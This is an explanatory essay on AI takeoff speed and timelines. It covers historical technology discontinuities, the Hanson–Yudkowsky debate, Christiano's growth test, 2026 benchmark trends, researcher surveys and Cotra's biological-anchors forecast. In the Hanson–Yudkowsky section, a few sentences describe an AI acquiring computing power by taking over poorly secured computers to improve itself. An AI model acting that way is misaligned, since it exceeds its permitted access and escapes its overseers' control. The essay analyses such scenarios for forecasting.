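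Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a similar extrapolation by the historian Henry Adams, who used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly disagreements about how technology changes, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle. AI Impacts' study narrows that disagreement, but someone still has to choose which curve to extrapolate.

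The study includes only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people credit with starting the current period of AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

Grace's most relevant finding for takeoff may be that the rate of progress sometimes changed sharply when a jump occurred. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress to follow.

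### What the nuclear case can prove

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table and a favourite example in arguments about AI. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that hopes of getting energy from splitting atoms were moonshine, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says that the next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, had the idea that proved Rutherford wrong. Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he was walking through London, thinking about Rutherford's statement, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. He had recently read an H. G. Wells novel that predicted atomic bombs.

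Szilard thought a neutron could make a nucleus release more neutrons, which would do the same to other nuclei. If each reaction sets off two more, the eightieth round has about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it. The first chain reaction followed in December 1942, and the first bomb in July 1945.

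Some physicists remained doubtful after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi disagreed with him about how to respond to that estimate, objecting that ten per cent is not remote.

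Rutherford's case proves that a leading scientist can dismiss a technology about twelve years before somebody builds it, but it does not show how often this happens. A writer could find an equally vivid example whether events overturned two in every hundred such dismissals or forty. To estimate the rate, someone would have to collect dismissals before knowing how they turned out, including all those about machines that still do not exist. Rutherford's error was also smaller than it sounds, because he was speaking of the means and knowledge available in 1933, and the proton beams he had in mind were hopeless as a source of energy.

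Grace lists several features that could explain why the bomb came so suddenly. Fission released a new kind of energy, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time scientists realized a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort to build one. This last feature fits AI poorly, because companies have been pursuing AGI openly, with rising budgets, for years. The critical threshold fits better, because an intelligence explosion would also start when a feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself. Nuclear weapons may not have been a sudden improvement in cost, since AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

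### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the lone project

A technology can also arrive suddenly in the sense that one group gets far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether this could happen with AI. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI could start improving itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected many small innovations, shared across an economy, with no one getting so far ahead.

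Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before most people had heard of them. If a small group could become dominant by building tools that improve tools, his team had an excellent chance. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

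He also pointed to the appearance of humans, farming and industry, after each of which the world economy grew a hundred or more times faster. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. The spread of farming was closer to an even split between farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them, and the first industrial regions gained only a modest advantage. Hanson attributed this decline in the first movers' advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, which let followers catch up.

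Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong comparisons. He preferred to compare chimpanzees and humans, whose brains have almost the same areas but whose abilities are vastly different. He took this as weak evidence that a few changes in design can produce a huge gain. Farming and industry had sped up the economy without redesigning human brains, he argued, whereas an AI could rewrite its own design. He added that an AI making slow progress could suddenly acquire far more computing power by renting it or taking over poorly secured computers. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical.

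Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of intelligence comes from architecture (a few deep design principles) and how much from content (a vast stock of knowledge and skills). Hanson compared a mind to New York, which does well because of everything already in it, so a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. Large language models have since supported part of each man's argument. They acquire most of their knowledge from an enormous body of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest, but they absorb it with a fairly general learning method. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but today's systems were not built that way.

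Several companies now have models of similar ability, which looks more like Hanson's picture than like one project in a basement. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, because he was describing what happens after an AI becomes good enough to redesign itself. He also said that his argument did not require a takeoff in a week, and that two years would be fast enough. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. In a 2011 debate, Hanson still called Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance worth protecting against, and said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed only about the probability.

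### Slow takeoff as a test of output

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a testable definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth in world output on record.

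Christiano expected the slow version because a weaker form of a technology is usually easier to build and arrives earlier. AI that could raise growth to 50% a year should therefore appear before AI that could raise it to 100%. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts a 2021 discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In Christiano's version, AI would already have transformed much of society by the time AGI arrived, and output would have been growing extremely fast for several years. In Yudkowsky's version, AGI's arrival would be an abrupt phase change.

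AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general form of Christiano's test to the past. The group checked whether each doubling of world output came after an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. They found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff would therefore have no precedent in the past five thousand years. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, so the two exceptions deserve less confidence than the many ordinary cases after them.

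World output may be a poor measure of progress in AI, however. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because a small sector hardly affects total output until it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy. Suppose the rest of the economy produces a constant 100 units and AI output grows tenfold every year. When AI produces 12.5 units, the total is 112.5. A year later AI produces 125 units and the total has doubled to 225. Total output had risen by only an eighth before that year, so there was no earlier four-year doubling, although AI had been growing at the same rate all along.

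A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This definition covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a takeoff might take three years by this measure and thirty by a measure of actual output.

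### Two measurements of the same six months

AI progress in 2026 looks steady or sudden depending on the index used. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024. METR has reported an acceleration on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, but Epoch AI's public index does not show one.

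ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Epoch index rose by perhaps 8 points over the same period.

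The rise looks much less sudden under AI Impacts' formula. The best score rose by about 30 points in the four months from March to July. The next 32.5 points took about six weeks, when at the earlier rate they would have taken a little over four months, so the jump was equivalent to about three months of progress. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years. A straight line may also be the wrong trend for a score that cannot go above 100%. The ratio of points won to points missed roughly tripled every month both before and after July. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they fit steady improvement quite well.

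The benchmark's designers chose puzzles that people could solve and existing models could not. Scores on such a test start near zero and can only flatten out near the top, so any steady improvement will take models through the middle quickly. The software around the model also affects scores. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the like-for-like comparison.

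A combined index can also hide a real jump. If AGI depends on one ability that models still lack, such as learning from very little experience, a sudden gain in that ability might barely move an average of many benchmarks. A narrow test like ARC-AGI-3 is better than the Epoch index at detecting when models gain such an ability, though the index is better evidence about general progress.

### From capability to economic effect

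A sudden gain in capability need not have a sudden effect on the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages, each with its own delays: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow AI further in medicine and other areas where errors are dangerous.

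They also warn that counting users overstates adoption. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the argument that AI could affect the economy much faster than electricity did. "Explosive" here means about ten times the present growth rate, or roughly 30% a year. In standard growth models, a society can accumulate machines by saving and investing, but it cannot accumulate workers in the same way. Unlike electricity, AI that could replace workers in most jobs would remove this limit, because investors could build more of it.

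Suppose output is proportional to *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is machinery and *L* is labour. With a fixed number of workers, doubling the machinery raises output by only 32%, and the next doubling costs twice as much. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, investment can double both inputs, so output doubles and can pay for another doubling. Technology would probably improve along the way. If each doubling of inputs also made the economy 10% more productive, output would rise 2.2-fold, and at a constant rate of saving the next doubling would take about 9% less time. Growth would keep accelerating until something stopped it.

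Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. They find most of them unlikely to be decisive, but conclude only that explosive growth is plausible and that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Their argument depends on AI being able to broadly replace human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will reach that point quickly, so most of the disagreement is about whether and when that will happen.

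The figures for 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Whether this is slow depends on whether growth is linear or exponential. If the share keeps rising by 6 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% in almost ten years, but if it keeps growing by about 35% a year, it will take a little over four. Firms can also use AI without it affecting their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

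Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change, but even there, much of the gain in coding does not reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Writing more code evidently does not remove the other obstacles to making a product people want.

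These data are a weaker test of Erdil and Besiroglu, because they predict nothing unusual until AI can replace most workers, which it cannot yet do. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, which Tom's Hardware put at 77% more than the year before. But companies can build data centres without gaining the equivalent of more workers. If AI began to replace labour broadly, software releases and sales should start to keep pace with the code, and the same should happen in other industries. The decades that factories needed to adapt to electricity would then be a less reliable guide, because much of that delay came from people having to reorganise their work, and AI could do some of the reorganising.

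## Surveys of AI researchers

The history of other technologies suggests how often sudden leaps occur, but not when AGI will arrive. Pollsters have asked AI researchers for dates since the 1970s, and one group has repeated nearly the same questions since 2016. The typical respondent now expects human-level machines much sooner than respondents did a decade ago. However, small changes in wording shift the predicted date by ten years or more, so the trend toward earlier dates is better evidence than any particular date.

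### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 experts in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which people associated with particular camps. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later surveys use a more demanding definition, in which HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

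Respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean year for 50% was later than the median, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised it. About 4% said the probability would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. The averages exclude those answers.

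Attendees of two AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their median 50% date was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. Without the AGI group, the overall median would probably have been close to 2050. Enthusiasts were also more likely to reply. The response rate was 65% at the AGI conferences, 29% among the hundred most-cited authors in AI and 10% in a Greek professional association.

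Earlier polls showed even larger differences between groups. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of the 123 respondents thought it would take more than fifty years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave 2040 as the date by which there was a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a person in conversation. The two polls differed in their questions as well as their respondents.

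### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts samples researchers more systematically, inviting everyone who published at leading AI venues in a given year, regardless of their interest in AGI. It has kept the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) across its surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
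| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

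The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the 50% date moved 13 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, which probably changed many people's minds. But AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two venues to six, so some of the movement may come from asking different people. Repeated surveys of the same panel of forecasters, which sometimes includes superforecasters, are better at separating changes of opinion from changes in the sample.

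Low response rates are a bigger problem. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as seniority or country, but less so about opinions, because AI Impacts could not look up the opinions of people who did not reply.

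Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in AI, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

### How the wording moves the date

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, one group of respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, and a different group gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. The 10% dates fell in the same order, with HLMI by 2027 and full automation by 2037.

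Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation of jobs should be possible by the time high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI to outperform people at everything, including AI research, for two generations while the world carries on as normal.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to think about when automating an occupation would be feasible, not when businesses would adopt the machines. Adoption delays therefore shouldn't explain why respondents expected automating occupations to take longer, although Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have ignored the instructions, which would be a reason to distrust the answers.

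The examples respondents had in mind may better explain the gap. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts had them consider particular occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a priest or a judge may give a much later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. This is a guess, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still do not know why the gap is so large.

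The 50% date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between this date and the earlier 50% date for HLMI narrowed from 104 years to 69 and then 56.

The other anomaly is that forecasts of the same event depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the probability of HLMI would reach a given level, such as 50%, and others for the probability that HLMI would exist in a given number of years, such as 20. Both answers are points on the same cumulative curve, so the two framings should produce the same forecast. But people who give a probability for a fixed year imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

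Suppose a researcher in 2023 would name 2045 as the year when the probability reaches 50%, but might say 30% if asked about 2043 instead. Both answers could be true only if the probability rose by 20 percentage points between 2043 and 2045, which is a strange thing to believe about dates two decades away. Most respondents probably don't notice the conflict, because each sees only one version of the question.

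AI Impacts combines the versions into a single forecast. It fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may not match any respondent's view. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2035 and the other half that it would arrive in 2100, the average would stay at 50% between those years.

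For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a median. It pools the answers about tasks and occupations, and reports a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all of them will be feasible. This 55-year range describes the data more fairly than the single year 2047. However, pooling treats the contradiction between the two sets of answers as ordinary uncertainty, and analysts still have to decide how much weight to give each question.

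All this suggests that most respondents have no settled timeline and work out an answer when asked, and that the question affects what they consider. Their answers are still informative. AI Impacts used nearly identical wording each time, so any bias from the wording should affect every survey in much the same way. The dates for both HLMI and full automation moved earlier after 2022, which is decent evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, even if 2042 itself is too uncertain to plan around.

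### The record of earlier predictions

Researchers might also be repeating a mistake made by earlier forecasters. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, most of them from published statements going back to 1950. After reducing each prediction to a single date, they found that more than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

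Müller and Bostrom mention that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks. If researchers always said "in about 20 years", the predicted date would move a year later every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, it instead moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and the predicted wait shrank from 45 years to 18. But 18 years is within the range in which Armstrong and Sotala found many failed predictions. Another survey could help, since a wait that stopped shrinking would look like the old pattern.

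The predictions in the review are not a fair sample of expert opinion, because people who publish a date for human-level AI may be bolder than colleagues who don't. Armstrong and Sotala also had to use judgement to turn vague statements into single years. No prediction in the collection had come true by 2012, so they could show that confident forecasts had failed but could not identify what a successful forecast looks like.

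### Intelligence explosions and extremely bad outcomes

In all of these surveys, respondents who considered what would follow human-level AI were cautious about a fast takeoff. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after high-level machine intelligence was achieved. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The most-cited authors gave lower medians of 5% and 50%.

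In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the researchers' answers.

| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
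|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of them therefore thought the argument was probably wrong, but only about a quarter considered it very unlikely. The same researchers gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty. They were judging a hypothetical in 2016, but by September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) had reported that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

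Questions about catastrophe attract the most publicity. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2023 the median was again 5% on most versions of the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10%. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey the median rose to 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at 18%, because some respondents gave very large figures.

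Müller and Bostrom also reported a mean of 18% for an existential catastrophe, but the match is partly a coincidence. Their figure includes a mean of 24% among participants at the AGI conferences and 8% among the most-cited researchers. The latter group resembles AI Impacts' respondents more closely, so concern among mainstream researchers has probably grown since 2013.

Critics have objected to both the question and the attention it gets. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about priorities, and a 5% estimate could be correct even if the complaint is valid. Portfolio mentions another study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could write in their main concern and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are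 compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction figure by noting that the survey used four different wordings and got similar answers to all of them. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. But the answers contain an inconsistency like the one in the timelines. In 2023 the median was 10% for the wording about people losing control of advanced AI, but 5% for the wording that covered extinction from AI advances of any kind. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Different respondents answered the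 two questions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar.

Low response rates also matter here. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers to the extinction questions in the 2024 survey, 51% of which put the chance at 10% or more. Those answers came from about 760 people, or 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited. The true share among all invited researchers is surely higher than 4%, but the results are consistent with a share well below half.

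Interviews with employees of the leading companies partly fill the gap in the sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews show that some people inside the companies hold such views but not how common those views are.

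Despite high estimates of risk, researchers disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents preferred faster global development over the next five years, 34% preferred slower, and 29% preferred the current pace. In AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

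### Whether current methods can reach AGI

Researchers' timelines for AGI depend partly on whether they think today's methods are enough to produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, about the future of the field for a 2025 report. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

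Opinion was more divided in a smaller survey by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the difference between 76% and 52.4% does not show that opinion changed.

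Some people who think AGI needs a breakthrough also think it is close or already here. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have given both that answer and one of these three. Sceptics who cite surveys like these as evidence of long timelines are assuming that breakthroughs take a long time.

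Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a mathematical argument against large language models. They produce text one piece at a time, and any piece may be a mistake that irreversibly ruins the answer. If the chance of such a mistake is *e* at each step, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, a model would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time.

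The formula assumes that models cannot notice and repair their mistakes. A model that corrected 99% of them would have an effective error rate of 0.01% and would complete 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. Evidence from 2026 favours this reply. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April 2026, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. Such tasks require far more than 1,000 small steps. Models still fail more often on longer tasks, so errors do accumulate, but much more slowly than the formula predicts.

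LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that human-level AI will need a model of its surroundings learned from sources such as video. AI's success at software is almost no evidence for or against this claim. The claim matters a great deal for HLMI, which covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, but less for a definition like the one in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. LeCun could be right about HLMI even if AGI of that kind arrived soon.

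The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different criticism, that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks AI will need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 counts against the stronger forms of this criticism, because the puzzles are unfamiliar. But GPT-6 Astra still missed more than a third of the points in the like-for-like comparison, so it is not yet reliable on new problems.

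Marcus can also point out that today's systems are no longer pure neural networks. They write and run programs, search for information and store notes, and he regards these tools as support for his hybrid approach. People who expect current methods to succeed consider the same tools part of those methods. If a system reached AGI by writing its own code, the two sides might agree on when AGI arrived but still disagree about who was right.

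Memory may be the clearest remaining test of progress toward AGI. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, because models are already clever enough for most knowledge work and are steadily losing their other weaknesses. It also says progress could stall if models cannot learn continuously on the job and written notes prove a poor substitute. An employee who had to reread a notebook every morning could do many jobs, but would struggle in one that takes months of practice to learn.

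## Biological anchors and priors from past failure

In 2020 and 2021, two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to calculate when advanced AI would arrive instead of surveying opinion, using assumptions that readers could inspect and change. Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Davidson (2021) worked from little more than the number of years in which researchers had tried and failed to build AGI, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Both relied on judgement for their most important inputs.

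Cotra's forecast mattered in practice because Open Philanthropy's view of when transformative AI would arrive could affect much of the AI safety field. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the field's money.

### How Cotra turned biology into a date

Cotra's draft report runs to more than 200 pages, and Epoch AI has published a guide to it. Her target was a "transformative model", a single AI that would have at least the impact of the industrial revolution when run in many copies. She assumed that computing power was the main obstacle, and measured it in basic arithmetic operations. The calculation has four steps:

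1. Estimate how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using several comparisons with biology.
2. Give each estimate a weight, and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. Project algorithmic efficiency, the price of computing and the amount developers will spend.
4. For each year, find the probability that developers can afford the required number of operations.

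The comparisons in the first step are the "biological anchors".

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
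| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-like model with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

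For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If the first neurons appeared roughly 10^16 seconds ago, a total of 10^41 operations works out to about 10,000 per second per animal.

The lifetime anchor needed more adjustment. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated that matching a brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so Davidson puts a lifetime's learning at 10^24 operations. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had a substantial chance of being transformative.

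The three neural network anchors start with a model that does as much computation as a brain. Cotra estimated how many parameters (the numbers a network learns) such a model would have, and how much data it would take to train them. The amount of data depends on the "horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Training can correct a wrong guess at the next word immediately, but the results of a business decision may take months to appear. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

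Her projections of what developers could afford are simpler. From 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Each trend eventually reaches a limit, such as 1% of the largest economy's GDP for spending. Until then, the yearly factors are about 1.32, 1.32 and 1.41, or about 2.5 combined.

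Suppose developers can afford the equivalent of 10^27 operations at the start of 2025. The medium-horizon anchor requires 30 million times as many. If the number they can afford grows 2.5-fold a year, they reach the anchor in about 19 years, around 2044. Cotra did this kind of calculation for the whole range of possible requirements and got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

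In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her most important reason was that she now thought an AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could soon develop the other abilities. She had previously pictured an AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research. She also thought that short training horizons were more likely to suffice, and that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold correction moves the date by only two and a half years.

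### Assumed and actual growth

None of those changes directly corrected the rate of algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be Cotra's largest error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, draws on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 between her assumptions, those in a 2023 extension of her model, and newer data from Epoch AI. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 in the example above, perhaps because Cotra expected a faster build-up before 2025.)

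Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs, which made a modest difference. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the newer estimate is 200%, a tripling. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of her underestimate of growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

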